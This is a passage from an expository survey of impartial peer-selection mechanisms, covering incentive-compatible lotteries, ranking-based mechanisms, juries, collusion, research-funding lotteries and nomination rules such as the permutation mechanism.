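Always choosing C yields 0.60. Making C the sole juror also yields 0.60, because C's type is informative about which of the other two is worth choosing. The best deterministic mechanism yields 0.65. It makes A the sole juror and gives the good to C if A reports *right* and to B if A reports *left*. Setting each of the seven promises to a half-chance yields 0.70, more than any other DIC mechanism.

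At *right, up, front*, this optimal mechanism tosses a coin between A, who is worth nothing, and C, who is worth 3/4. A gets a half-chance because B and C make the same reports when A is *left* and worth 1, and the principal cannot use A's own report to tell the two cases apart. After seeing all the reports, the principal knows that C is better but must still toss the coin. Niemeyer and Preusser point out that the principal must be able to commit to this, and a funding agency would find it awkward to justify the toss to C.

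The best mechanism also depends on C's value. If C were worth 1 instead of 3/4, always choosing C would do as well as any other mechanism. If C were worth only 1/2, making C a juror who never wins would do just as well. For values between 1/2 and 1, the lottery is the only optimum, and it uses C both as a candidate and as a source of information about the others.

### When lotteries are needed

Suppose that the principal may keep the good and that every agent has at least two possible types. Niemeyer and Preusser show that every environment then has an optimal deterministic mechanism if there are just two agents or if every agent has exactly two types. With three or more agents, at least one of whom has three or more types, some environments have no optimal deterministic mechanism.

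The third type matters partly because it allows a circle with an odd number of promises, such as the seven here. Each profile in the last column of the table differs from the next in one agent's report, and the seventh change returns to the first profile. A's report changes twice, B's changes twice, and C's changes three times, from *centre* to *back*, then to *front*, then to *centre* again. With only two types, a report has to change an even number of times to return to where it began, so any such circle has an even number of steps. The principal can then keep every other promise, which is exactly half of them, so half-chances offer no improvement.

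Two agents cannot produce an odd circuit either, because neighbouring promises always go to different agents and the changes must alternate between them. The shortest possible odd circuit has seven steps. Some agent's report must change an odd number of times, so at least three, and another agent's report must change between each of these changes and the next. That makes at least six steps, and the next odd number is seven.

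Odd circles of this kind are the only reason to use a lottery that is not a mixture of deterministic mechanisms. The proof uses the theory of *perfect graphs*, in particular a theorem that Vašek Chvátal published in 1975. The theorem implies that all extreme points are deterministic exactly when the feasibility graph is perfect. Here, that means the graph contains no odd circle of seven or more promises in which only neighbours conflict. Every non-deterministic extreme point has such a circle among the promises it leaves to chance.

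Niemeyer and Preusser show that the conditions change slightly when the good must be given away. Deterministic mechanisms are enough if there are at most three agents, if no agent has more than two types, or if all but two agents have nothing to report. In all other cases, some environment requires a lottery.

Random extreme points are also very common. With three or more agents, the share of extreme points that are deterministic goes to zero as the number of types grows. For three agents with ten types each, there are at most 2^130 deterministic mechanisms and more than 2^179 random extreme points. There are more random ones because half-chances can be combined in many more ways than full promises. For any given report by C, the principal cannot make a full promise to both A and B, but can promise each of them a half-chance.

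This count is weak evidence of how often a funder would need a lottery. Each extreme point is the unique optimum in some environment, but that environment may be unusual. The count also does not measure the gain from using any of them. In the two examples above, the lottery improves on the best deterministic mechanism by about 17 per cent and 8 per cent.

### Hard to compute, hard to describe

A principal who dislikes lotteries might look for the best deterministic mechanism. In 2023 Niemeyer and Preusser left open how hard it is to find this mechanism, and in a later paper they proved that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method that always finds it would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none is known.

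The problem is this hard even with three agents, A, B and C. A host who wants to invite as many guests as possible without inviting two who have quarrelled faces a standard NP-hard problem, which can be rewritten as a search for promises. For each guest v, there is a promise to C that applies when A and B both report v. For each quarrel e between guests v and w, there are two linking promises, one to A when B reports v and C reports e, and one to B when A reports w and C reports e. All these promises have the same positive weight, and every other promise has a negative weight.

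Each quarrel then creates a chain of conflicts in which the promise for v conflicts with the first link, the first link with the second, and the second with the promise for w. The principal can keep one of the two links unless it keeps the promises for both guests, in which case it can keep neither. It therefore loses nothing by dropping the promise for one of any two quarrelling guests and keeping a link instead. The largest number of promises it can keep is the number of quarrels plus the largest number of guests who all get along, so a quick way to find the best deterministic mechanism would also solve the host's problem.

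Allowing lotteries makes the problem easier. The principal then maximises a weighted sum of chances, subject to a limit at each profile. This is a linear program, which standard methods solve in time that grows only moderately with the size of the table of profiles. When every agent has two types, there is always an optimal mechanism without lotteries, so the same methods find the best deterministic mechanism.

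Niemeyer and Preusser conclude from hardness results that exactly optimal mechanisms are "impractically complex", according to the abstract of the version forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*. The reasoning is that a simple formula for deriving the best mechanism from peer values would let a computer find that mechanism quickly, which is impossible if the problem is as hard as most computer scientists believe.

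That argument works against a formula that is both general and quick to apply. The best mechanism can still be simple in a particular case. For the three agents with numbers, for instance, the best rule takes one sentence to state. A general description can also be short but slow to apply, since "keep the compatible promises with the largest total weight" completely describes the best deterministic mechanism. A linear program finds the best random mechanism, so the hardness of finding the best deterministic one does not by itself show that the best random one is complex.

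The practical conclusion is still reasonable, but much of the difficulty comes from size. With ten agents who have ten types each, there are ten billion possible promises, and even a method whose running time grows moderately with the table would be slow. With thirty agents and only two types each, there are about a billion profiles. A rule can cover that many cases and still be easy to explain. A review panel may also face billions of possible combinations of reports, and "the panel picks the candidate it expects to be best" covers all of them. The exact optimum has no comparable instruction that a funder could both publish and carry out. Whether one promise is worth making depends on the promises it conflicts with, and their value depends on further conflicts. A small change in one agent's peer value can therefore alter what the mechanism does at profiles where that agent is not a contender.

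### Counting every report equally

Agents might accept a complicated mechanism more easily if it were anonymous, meaning that an agent's chances did not depend on who among the others sent which report. Anonymity protects the agents' privacy when they judge one another and gives them equal voting rights. It also makes the mechanism simpler, because the principal only has to count reports.

Niemeyer and Preusser prove that if all agents have the same set of possible reports and the good must be given away, every anonymous DIC mechanism ignores the reports. Agents' chances of getting the good can still differ, and the principal could even choose the same agent every time. The earlier example of three interchangeable agents, where every DIC mechanism did exactly as well as drawing lots, is a special case.

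For mechanisms without lotteries, the proof is short. Suppose that agent i can make agent j win by changing its report from x to y, while everybody else's report stays the same. By assumption, j did not win before the change. Neither did i, because i loses after the change and its own report cannot affect whether it wins. So the change takes the good from some third agent and gives it to j. Now swap the reports of i and j. By anonymity, the swap does not affect whether any third agent wins, so when j changes its report from x to y, a third agent again loses the good. Agent j cannot win it by changing its own report, so it goes to i. Therefore j wins whenever i reports y, and i wins whenever j reports y. If both report y, both must win, which is impossible. Niemeyer and Preusser extend the result to lotteries with a longer argument that adds up the agents' influence on one another across all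 pairs.

The result fails if the principal may keep the good. The principal can then draw one agent at random as the only candidate and ask all the others whether to give that agent the good, counting their answers equally. This rule is anonymous and DIC, and it uses the reports. The result also fails if agents have different ballots, as when each must nominate somebody else. The principal can then draw one ballot at random and give the good to the agent named on it, so each agent's chance of getting the good is proportional to the number of nominations it receives.

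A principal who must give the good away and wants everyone to fill in the same form can require less than full anonymity. Niemeyer and Preusser consider rules under which all the agents who influence a given agent's chances do so equally, while others may have no influence. Among deterministic DIC mechanisms, only jury mechanisms that count the jurors' votes equally satisfy this, so the principal has to decide in advance whose reports to use.

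## Ranking agents by peer value

If the good always went to the agent with the highest peer value, agents would have reason to lie, and optimal DIC mechanisms are too complicated to use. Niemeyer and Preusser propose a compromise called the *ranking-based mechanism*. It picks at random among the agents whose peer values would rank highly no matter what those agents themselves reported.

### An example with six agents

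Suppose each of six agents gives one other agent a score between 0 and 1, and this score is the other agent's peer value.

| Agent | Peer value | Place | Gives a score to | Worst place its own report could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | C | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | A | 2 |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | D | 4 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 | B | 4 |
| E | 0.3 | 5 | F | 6 |
| F | 0.1 | 6 | E | 6 |

If the highest peer value wins, the good should go to A. But B decides A's peer value, and can win by lowering it from 0.9 to anything below 0.8. B's own peer value stays at 0.8, since it depends only on D's report.

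Drawing a winner at random from the top three doesn't solve the problem. D is in fourth place and decides B's score. If D gives B a score of 0.2, D moves up to third and gains a one-third chance of winning.

### The mechanism

An agent's *rank* is its place divided by the number of agents n, so the best rank among 1,000 agents is 0.001 and the worst is 1. The principal chooses a threshold p in advance and then proceeds as follows.

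1. Compute each agent's peer value from the others' reports.
2. Rank the agents by peer value, breaking ties in an order fixed beforehand.
3. For each agent, hold the others' reports fixed, go through every report the agent could have sent, and find the worst rank it could have received. This is the agent's *robust rank*.
4. Give every agent whose robust rank is at most p and whose peer value is not negative a chance of 1/(pn). Keep the good with whatever chance is left.

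If pn is a whole number, one can picture the last step as a draw with pn tickets. Each agent that passes gets one ticket, and the principal holds the rest.

With p = 1/2, the six agents compete for three tickets. A and B get one each. C ranks third, but would have ranked fourth if it had given D a high score, so C gets nothing and the principal keeps the third ticket.

Now suppose B lies and lowers A's score to 0.2. A falls to fifth place and loses its ticket, and C and D now pass. B still has one ticket, so it gains nothing from the lie.

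The mechanism is DIC because an agent's report doesn't affect its own chance of winning. That chance depends only on the agent's peer value and robust rank. The peer value depends only on the others' reports, and so does the robust rank, because step 3 considers every report the agent could have sent.

The chances also never add up to more than 1. An agent's actual rank is one of the ranks considered in step 3, so it is at least as good as the robust rank. Every agent that passes is therefore among the top pn agents, and there are enough tickets for all of them.

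The principal cannot share its leftover tickets among the agents that pass, because an agent's report can affect how many others pass. Suppose A really deserves 0.2, so that B, C and D pass and each has a one-third chance. If B exaggerated A's value, only A and B would pass. Dividing the good equally between them would raise B's chance to one half, so B would lie.

When peer values are average grades, an agent's worst rank is the one it would get by giving everybody else full marks. Niemeyer and Preusser describe step 3 as a check for a conflict of interest, and they write in their 2024 abstract that the mechanism denies the good to agents "suspected of having evaluated their peers dishonestly". But an agent can report honestly and still fail the check, as C did.

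The mechanism is also easy to compute. With 1,000 agents and 100 possible reports each, the principal needs at most 100,000 rankings, one for each report that each agent could have sent. It doesn't have to consider all the combinations of reports that make the exact optimum hard to compute.

### How often the principal keeps the good

The loss from using the mechanism depends on how much agents can affect their own ranks. *Informational size*, written δ, is the most that any one agent can change its own rank by changing its report. δ can differ between sets of reports.

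Take an agent whose actual rank is p − δ or better. Its own report can worsen that rank by at most δ, so its robust rank is at most p and it passes. There are (p − δ)n such agents. If their peer values are not negative, each has a chance of 1/(pn), and the good goes to somebody with probability at least

(p − δ)n / (pn) = 1 − δ/p.

In the example with six agents, δ is 1/6 and p is 1/2, so the bound is 2/3, which is exactly how often the principal gives the good away.

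Suppose that 1,000 agents each know 10 neighbours and that each agent's peer value depends only on its neighbours' reports. An agent can move at most 10 others past itself, so δ is at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. With p = 0.1, the principal gives the good away at least 90 per cent of the time. With 100 such agents, δ can be as large as 0.1 and the bound falls to zero. The principal might still give the good away fairly often, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

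A single well-connected agent does less harm than the formula implies. If one of the 1,000 agents is a village head who knows everyone, informational size could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless. But the head's influence worsens only the head's own robust rank. At least 89 of the top 90 agents still pass, so the principal still gives the good away at least 89 per cent of the time. The head may never win, and would then effectively be a juror.

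Informational size can also be small when everyone knows something about everyone else. Suppose 1,001 agents rate each other from 1 to 5, and each agent's peer value is the average of the ratings it receives. One rater can change an average by at most 4/1,000, or 0.004. If the averages are spread evenly between 2 and 4, an agent can move only about two of the other 1,000 agents past itself in the ranking.

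The mechanism does badly if the averages are nearly equal. An agent could then have put almost everyone else ahead of itself by rating them all 5, so almost nobody passes and the principal keeps the good. This failure is awkward because the agents would all have been about equally good choices.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold restricts the draw to the best agents, but more of them fail the check. Raising it makes it more likely that somebody gets the good, but that agent may be less deserving.

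Suppose the peer values of the 1,000 agents with 10 neighbours each are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the highest is about 1. The table shows how often the principal is sure to give the good away at different thresholds, and the average payoff this guarantees.

| Threshold p | Good given away at least | Guaranteed payoff, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 90% | 0.86 |
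| 0.14 | 93% | 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 97% | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 98% | 0.74 |

The best threshold here is about 0.14, close to the square root of 2δ. As informational size shrinks, the principal can be more selective and still give the good away more often. With 100,000 agents who each know 10 neighbours, the best threshold is about 0.014 and the guaranteed payoff rises to about 0.99.

Niemeyer and Preusser's Theorem 6 gives a general version of this result for a sequence of environments in which the number of agents grows and large values of δ become increasingly unlikely. If the sequence is also *regular*, the gap between the principal's expected payoffs from the best ranking-based mechanism and the best DIC mechanism goes to zero.

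Regularity means that the best agent has many close competitors. Precisely, for any margin ε, some fixed share of the agents almost certainly have peer values within ε of the highest, however many agents there are. Evenly spread peer values satisfy this, since about 5 per cent of the agents are then within 0.05 of the top.

The proof first fixes p and lets the number of agents grow. Since δ/p goes to zero, the principal almost never keeps a good that it would rather give away. The winner is always among the top share p of the agents, and regularity implies that these agents all have nearly the highest peer value if p is small enough. No DIC mechanism can give the principal more than the highest peer value, so the ranking-based mechanism comes close to the best possible payoff.

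Without regularity, the winner still comes from near the top of the ranking, but the principal may miss an exceptional agent. If one agent has a peer value of 1 and 999 others have 0.1, a draw with 100 tickets gives the exceptional agent at most a 1 per cent chance of winning. Niemeyer and Preusser consider regularity realistic for science funding, where reviewers struggle to tell the very best proposals apart.

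### Ranking compared with juries

A small jury can do badly in a large network. In a network of 1,000 agents where each agent knows 10 others, a jury of 20 knows at most 200 agents and cannot assess the rest. Under ranking, the principal receives reports from all the agents, and any of them can win.

Niemeyer and Preusser make a stronger claim, that juries can stay far from optimal even as informational size vanishes. Their example starts with three agents who each hold a number from 1 to 3, with 1 coming after 3. A is worth 1 if B and C hold the same number, and C is worth 1 if A and B do. B is worth 1 if A's number comes just after C's. In each of the nine equally likely cases, two agents are worth 1 and the third is worth 0.

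One juror's number gives no information about which of the other agents is worth choosing. Two jurors leave only one candidate, who is worth 1 with probability 2/3. The principal therefore earns 2/3 on average with any jury. Under ranking with p = 2/3, the two valuable agents always pass and each wins with probability 1/2, so the principal earns 1.

To get a large population, Niemeyer and Preusser put many independent copies of this group together, and they conclude in their 2024 version that a jury still earns only 2/3. This does not follow, because the principal can make A and B jurors in every group and C the candidate. The principal can then tell from the jurors' numbers which C's are worth 1, and needs only one of them. With ten groups, the chance that no C is worth 1 is 1 in 59,049.

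The same idea works in other sparse networks. Among 1,000 agents with 10 neighbours each, the principal can pick a candidate, make that agent's neighbours jurors, and repeat with the agents that remain. Each round uses up at most 11 agents, so this yields at least 91 candidates. All of a candidate's neighbours are jurors, so the principal learns every candidate's exact peer value.

If peer values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are unrelated to an agent's position in the network, the best of 91 candidates is worth about 0.99 on average. The ranking-based mechanism guarantees only 0.87 and cannot do much better at that threshold, because it draws at random from the top 14 per cent. With 100 agents, the jury still has at least ten candidates, the best of whom is worth about 0.91 on average, while the ranking-based mechanism guarantees at most 0.64.

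So a well-designed jury can do better than ranking when there is one good to give and the principal knows who is informed about whom. Niemeyer and Preusser also expect juries to do well in large groups where agents are interchangeable as sources of information or as recipients. But with a jury, most agents in the network can never receive the good, however deserving they are. A village or a research community might find this harder to accept than a lottery among the top-ranked.

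### Several goods

Ranking has a clearer advantage when there are many goods. If there are k identical goods and each agent wants one, the principal can draw k of the pn tickets, which gives every agent that passes a k/(pn) chance of receiving a good.

If pn equals k, the principal doesn't need a lottery. Suppose a funder has 100 grants for 1,000 applicants, each of whom can affect the peer values of 10 others. With p = 0.1, every applicant whose robust rank is in the top 100 receives a grant. The funder awards at least 90 grants, all to applicants whose actual rank is also in the top 100. The jury with 91 candidates would have to fund every candidate and still have nine grants left. A jury with more candidates could be more selective, but would have to judge some of them without hearing from all their neighbours. The credible subset mechanism, an earlier design for grant applicants who review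 one another, applies a similar check when filling several slots.

### When the principal cannot keep the good

It is sometimes unacceptable for the principal to keep the good, as with aid for poor households. It can also be unwise for an agency whose superiors might take unspent money as a sign that it needs less. Niemeyer and Preusser suggest naming a default agent, who receives the good whenever the principal would otherwise keep it. The principal must ignore the default agent's report, because that agent gains whenever others fail to pass.

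With 1,000 other agents, a δ of 0.01 and p = 0.1, the default agent could have up to a 10 per cent chance, compared with 1 per cent for each agent that passes. The principal can make this fairer by drawing the default agent by lot before collecting any reports.

A principal who may keep the good must be willing to keep it despite knowing that some agents deserve it. If agents expect the principal to give in and hold a second draw among those who passed, they again have a reason to influence who passes.

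### Models and the cost of evaluating

To compute a peer value, the principal needs a model of how reports relate to merit. A bad model leads the principal to make worse choices but gives agents no reason to lie, because the proof that the mechanism is DIC holds for any score computed only from the other agents' reports. A principal with no statistical model could use average grades instead.

The theory also assumes that agents already have their information, whereas reviewing a grant proposal takes time. Niemeyer and Preusser point out that this may strengthen the case for ranking, because if each agent has time to assess only a few others, informational size is small in a large group. But like any impartial mechanism, ranking does not reward agents for the effort they put into reviewing. Niemeyer and Preusser leave it to later work to account for the effort of reviewing and applying.

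### Favouritism

To stop agents from helping friends or co-authors, Niemeyer and Preusser suggest a stricter version of DIC under which agents cannot affect their own chances or their friends'. In a ranking-based mechanism, the principal could compute each agent's peer value without the reports of that agent's friends and find the worst rank that the agent and its friends could cause together.

This makes the check harder to pass. If each of the 1,000 agents has five friends and knows 10 others, an agent and its friends can affect up to 60 peer values. With p = 0.1, the guaranteed probability that the principal gives the good away falls from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. The principal also loses the friends' information, which may be the best available. Niemeyer and Preusser expect the approach to work well only if agents have few friends and little influence on their friends' ranks.

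The principal also has to know which agents are friends or enemies. In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025) study a principal who wants to give a grant to a needy agent when all the agents know who is needy. Any two agents are friends, enemies or impartial towards each other. If the principal knows which pairs are impartial, and every two agents have a third who is impartial towards both, a DIC mechanism can always select a needy agent if there is one, using only what impartial agents say about each other. If the principal does not know the relationships, no DIC mechanism can guarantee this.

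Agents who care about who wins can also help the principal, if they want the winner to be good at the job. Makihara notes that ranking-based mechanisms are only approximately optimal, and only in large networks. When agents benefit from a better recipient, a principal can sometimes do better by looking for a part of the network where two agents know everyone. The principal can reliably find the best agent in that part, so only agents outside it can be better than the winner.

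### Coalitions

DIC protects against lies by individuals but not against collusion. In the six-agent example, E and F are in the last two places and score each other. If each gives the other a score of 1, they take the top two places. Neither could fall below second place by changing its own report, so each has a one-third chance of winning, up from zero.

No DIC mechanism that uses the agents' reports can rule out all such agreements. Suppose a mechanism is *coalition-proof*, meaning that no group can increase its members' total chance of winning by lying together. A group may have just one member, so the mechanism must be DIC, and agent i's report cannot affect i's own chance. Take any two agents, i and j. Their total chance cannot depend on what they report, or they would gain by lying whenever truthful reports gave them a lower total. If i changes its report, i's chance and the total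 both stay the same, so j's chance must too. This holds for every pair, so nobody's report affects anybody's chance, and the mechanism is constant.

This definition assumes that members of a group can share what they gain, for instance by lottery. The result also holds if a group needs only to make one member better off and none worse off, since i can always help j without making itself worse off. But if every member must gain, a jury mechanism is coalition-proof, because jurors can never win. A candidate would have to reward a juror some other way, such as by returning the favour in a later round. Niemeyer and Preusser suggest studying collusion in repeated allocations for this reason.

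*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an analysis by Naghizadeh and Liu of a US National Science Foundation pilot in which applicants reviewed one another. They argued that even two colluding applicants could do significant harm.

### An incentive argument for funding lotteries

The usual argument for awarding grants by lottery is that peer review has limits. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that review panels cannot accurately identify the best proposals, and that reviewers' biases matter more when funders can support only a small share of proposals. They propose using peer review to select the most meritorious proposals, then drawing the winners from these at random.

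Ranking-based mechanisms provide a different argument for lotteries, which would hold even if reviewers could rank every proposal perfectly. When the reviewers are also applicants, a lottery lets the funder preserve their incentive to report honestly without withholding too many grants. Suppose a funder has 20 grants for 1,000 applicants, who can each affect 10 others. If it funds every applicant whose robust rank is in the top 20, it is sure to award at least ten grants. If it instead assigns one of 100 tickets to each applicant whose robust rank is in the top 100, then draws 20 tickets, it awards at least 18 grants on average. The average winner is slightly weaker, but far less money goes unspent. With 100 grants, the same funder could award at least 90 without a lottery, so the argument is strongest when grants are scarce.

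The British Academy already uses a partial lottery for its small research grants. Its Fellows check whether applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy then draws the winners at random from those that do. About 60 per cent of applications have met the threshold in each round. In 2025–26, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. The incentive argument hardly applies to this scheme because Fellows, not applicants, assess the applications.

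It would matter if the applicants reviewed each other. With 720 applications in the draw and 244 grants, each applicant would have a 33.89 per cent chance. Unfairly eliminating one rival would raise this to 33.94 per cent, so the draw would not be DIC, but the incentive to cheat would be tiny. If the funder instead gave the grants to the 244 highest-ranked applicants, the applicant ranked 245th could win one by pushing a single rival out of the top 244.

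## Selection from nominations, grades and rankings

In the results so far, the measure of a mechanism is the principal's average payoff, which depends on how likely the principal thinks each set of reports is. Another line of research uses no such probabilities and looks for an impartial rule that gives an acceptable result for every possible set of nominations, grades or rankings. With nominations, the ideal is to choose the agent who has the most, but that rule is not impartial, as the example of a, b and c showed. Researchers therefore ask how close an impartial rule can come to it.

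### Two modest requirements

In 2013 Holzman and Moulin studied the case where each agent nominates exactly one other and one agent must win. *Positive unanimity* requires that an agent win if everyone else nominates it, and *negative unanimity* requires that an agent not win if nobody nominates it. Olckers and Walsh report that Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule without lotteries satisfies both.

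With three agents, no impartial rule can satisfy even positive unanimity alone. Suppose a nominates b, b nominates c, and c nominates a. One of them must win, say a. By impariality, a must still win after switching its nomination from b to c. But then both a and b nominate c, so c must win by positive unanimity. The same argument rules out b and c as winners of the original vote.

In larger groups, a rule can satisfy positive unanimity if it gives up the other requirement. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2019) describes Holzman and Moulin's "majority with default", which names a default winner in advance. With 100 agents, the default agent wins unless another agent has more than 50 nominations from agents other than the default. The rule is impartial, but the default agent can win with no nominations while another agent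 has 50.

The conflict disappears if the principal can award extra prizes and there are at least four agents. Tamura and Ohseto's rule gives a prize to the agent with the most nominations, or to all those tied for the most. If a single agent leads by one nomination, the rule also gives a prize to any runner-up who nominated the leader. Such a runner-up could have tied with the leader by nominating someone else, but it wins a prize either way, so it has no reason to. But the number of prizes can vary a lot. If five agents stand in a circle and each nominates the next, all five win, and any one of them can reduce the number of winners to two by changing its nomination.

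*Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) points out that some awards have this flexibility, such as the Fields Medal, which goes to two, three or four mathematicians at a time. Under Tamura and Ohseto's rule, every winner is within one nomination of the top. No impartial rule can guarantee that every winner has the most nominations.

The principal can also leave the prize unassigned. Mackenzie, who studied the election of popes, analysed a rule that gives the prize to an agent with more than half of all nominations, and otherwise to nobody. The rule is impartial because an agent's ballot never affects how many nominations that agent receives, and no two agents can pass the threshold at once. It is also anonymous and satisfies positive unanimity.

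If somebody must win, the principal can draw one ballot at random and select the agent nominated on it. Mackenzie proved that this is the only impartial rule that is anonymous and never selects an agent with no nominations. An agent whom all 99 others nominate wins with probability 99 per cent, since the principal may draw that agent's own ballot. The rule does worse when nominations are scattered. If one of 100 agents has ten nominations and 90 others have one each, the winner has 1.9 nominations on average.

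### How close a lottery can come

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to measure this shortfall when agents may nominate as many others as they like, or nobody. For each set of ballots, the measure divides the winner's average number of nominations by the largest number that any agent has. The average is taken only over the rule's own random choices. A rule's *approximation ratio* is the lowest value of this fraction across all possible sets of ballots. The paper inverts the fraction, so a ratio of 1/4 here is 4 there.

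Without lotteries, the ratio is zero. Suppose a and b nominate each other and a wins. If b withdraws its nomination, b still cannot win, because its own nomination cannot affect whether it is selected, even though b is now the only agent with a nomination.

Extra prizes don't help if the principal must always award the same number. With three agents and two prizes, one agent, say c, gets no prize when nobody nominates anybody. There are four cases in which c abstains and a and b each either nominate c or abstain. In the three where c is nominated, c is the only nominee, so c must win a prize if the ratio is to be above zero. The principal awards eight prizes over the four cases, three of them to c, which leaves five for a and b. But a's ballot cannot affect whether a wins, so a wins in an even number of cases, and so does b, which means their prizes cannot total five. Alon and colleagues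 prove the same result for any number of agents and any fixed number of prizes smaller than the number of agents.

Their solution is a jury mechanism with a random jury. A coin toss makes each agent a voter or a candidate, and the candidate with the most nominations from voters wins. Suppose the most popular agent has N nominations. It is a candidate half the time, and when it is, an average of N/2 of its nominations come from voters. The winner has at least as many nominations from voters, so it has at least N/4 nominations on average across all coin tosses, and the ratio is at least 1/4.

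With only one nomination, the guarantee is 1/4, because the nomination counts only if the supporter is a voter and the nominee is a candidate. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) shows that this is the worst case. The guarantee rises to 3/8 if the most popular agent has two nominations, and to about 0.48 if it has 100. It cannot exceed 1/2, because the coin makes the most popular agent a voter half the time, and there may be no other agent with any nominations.

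#### Opening the ballots one at a time

Fischer and Klimm's *permutation mechanism* counts more of the ballots. The principal puts the agents in random order, and the first becomes the provisional leader. It then compares each later agent with the leader:

1. The newcomer's count includes nominations from all earlier agents except the leader.
2. The leader's count includes nominations from all agents who came before it in the order.
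3. If the newcomer's count is at least as high, the newcomer becomes the leader, and the old leader's ballot now counts too.

Whoever leads at the end wins. An agent's ballot counts only once that agent can no longer win, so the mechanism is impartial.

If the three agents from the start are honest, a nominates b and c, while b and c nominate each other. In the order a, c, b, the first comparison is a tie at zero between a and c, and c takes the lead because ties favour the newcomer. Agent a's ballot then gives b and c one nomination each, so they tie and b wins. Over all six orders, b and c each win three times. If c lies and nominates a instead of b, c still wins in three orders, but b wins in only one and a wins in two.

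*A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a short proof that the ratio is at least 1/2. Suppose the most popular agent has N supporters, and j of them come before it in the order. If this agent takes the lead, it has j counted nominations. If it doesn't, the current leader must already have at least j, because ties favour the newcomer and only the leader's own ballot, if it is one of the j, might not count yet. The leader's count never falls, so the eventual winner has at least j nominations. In a random order, j is equally likely to be any number from 0 to N, so its average is N/2.

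No impartial rule can guarantee more. Suppose a and b nominate each other and there are no other nominations. At least one of them, say b, wins with probability at most one half. If b withdraws its nomination, its chance of winning cannot change, because the rule is impartial. But b is then the only agent with a nomination, so the winner has at most half a nomination on average, when the best possible is one.

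This argument works only if some agent abstains. Fischer and Klimm show that if every agent must nominate somebody, the permutation mechanism achieves at least 7/12 and no impartial rule exceeds 3/4. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that the permutation mechanism achieves 2/3 if every agent makes exactly one nomination.

### When the favourite has many supporters

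These worst cases involve very few nominations, which is unusual in a large group. Bousquet and colleagues show that the permutation mechanism achieves almost 3/4 if the most popular agent has enough supporters. It does no better because this favourite may come too early in the order. Suppose the favourite has N supporters and some rival is sure to have about N/2 counted nominations. If the favourite comes in the first half of the order, fewer than N/2 of its supporters usually precede it, and the rival wins. Otherwise the favourite usually wins, so the average is about 3N/4.

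Their *slicing mechanism* fixes this by choosing a better order. The principal first draws a small random sample of agents, who give up their chance of winning, and uses their nominations to estimate everyone else's support. It sorts the other agents into groups by estimated support and considers the weakest group first. By the time it reaches the strongest group, it has eliminated most of the other agents and can count their ballots. The ratio comes as close to 1 as the principal likes if the most popular agent has enough supporters. The number needed depends on the target ratio, but not on the total number of agents.

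Caragiannis and colleagues measure the loss as a difference instead of a ratio. An *additive guarantee* limits how many fewer nominations the winner can have, on average, than the most popular agent. When each agent makes one nomination, they propose drawing a random sample of agents. Agents outside the sample become candidates if anyone in it nominates them, and the nominations of all non-candidates decide the winner.

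A larger sample is more likely to include one of the favourite's supporters, but it also produces more candidates, whose ballots the principal has to ignore. The best compromise is a sample of roughly the square root of the number of agents, which gives a shortfall of the same order. With 10,000 agents and a sample of 70, the bound on the average shortfall is 279 nominations. That is a small loss if the favourite has 5,000 nominations, but the bound guarantees nothing if the favourite has only 200.

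### Using a prediction without trusting it

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, suppose the principal has a prediction, perhaps from an expert or a language model that takes no part in the vote, of who will get the most nominations. *Consistency* is the approximation ratio when the prediction is right, and *robustness* is the ratio guaranteed whether or not it is right. Always choosing the predicted agent gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0.

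The permutation mechanism can be modified so that the predicted agent tends to come late in the order, after most of its supporters. The mechanism remains impartial as long as the prediction doesn't use the agents' ballots. If agents may abstain, its consistency and robustness add up to 1, and no impartial rule does better. At one extreme, the predicted agent always comes last. If it is then the only agent to nominate anybody, its ballot is never counted, so all agents tie at zero and it wins the tie.

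Predictions are more useful when every agent makes exactly one nomination. Putting the predicted agent last in the order then gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2, whereas the best known rule without a prediction achieves about 0.669. When up to two agents can win, the principal can go through the same order forwards and backwards, choosing one winner each time. If it puts the two predicted agents at opposite ends, consistency is 1 and robustness is still 1/2. No rule without lotteries can guarantee more than 1/2 in that setting.

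### Grades and several prizes

Funders usually collect grades or rankings and have several grants to award. Approximation is easier with several prizes than with one. Alon and colleagues divide the agents into groups at random and choose winners from each group using the other groups' reports. With suitable group sizes, the approximation ratio approaches 1 as the number of prizes grows. But if each group provides a fixed number of winners, a strong agent can lose because its group contains other strong agents.

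*Exact Dollar Partition*, by Aziz and colleagues, lets the reports determine how many winners each group provides:

1. Divide the agents into groups at random.
2. Have each agent split one imaginary dollar among agents in other groups, in proportion to the grades it gives them.
3. Give each group the same share of the prizes as its members received of the money.
4. Use a lottery to round these shares to whole numbers that add up to the number of prizes, then choose the agents in each group who received the most money.

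Suppose there are three prizes and three groups, which receive 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the money and so are due 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 prizes. The first group gets one prize and a 50 per cent chance of a second, while the other two have 90 and 60 per cent chances of getting one. The principal can arrange the lottery so that it always awards exactly three prizes. The rule is impartial because an agent's whole dollar always goes to other groups, so the agent cannot affect its own group's share or its place within the group.

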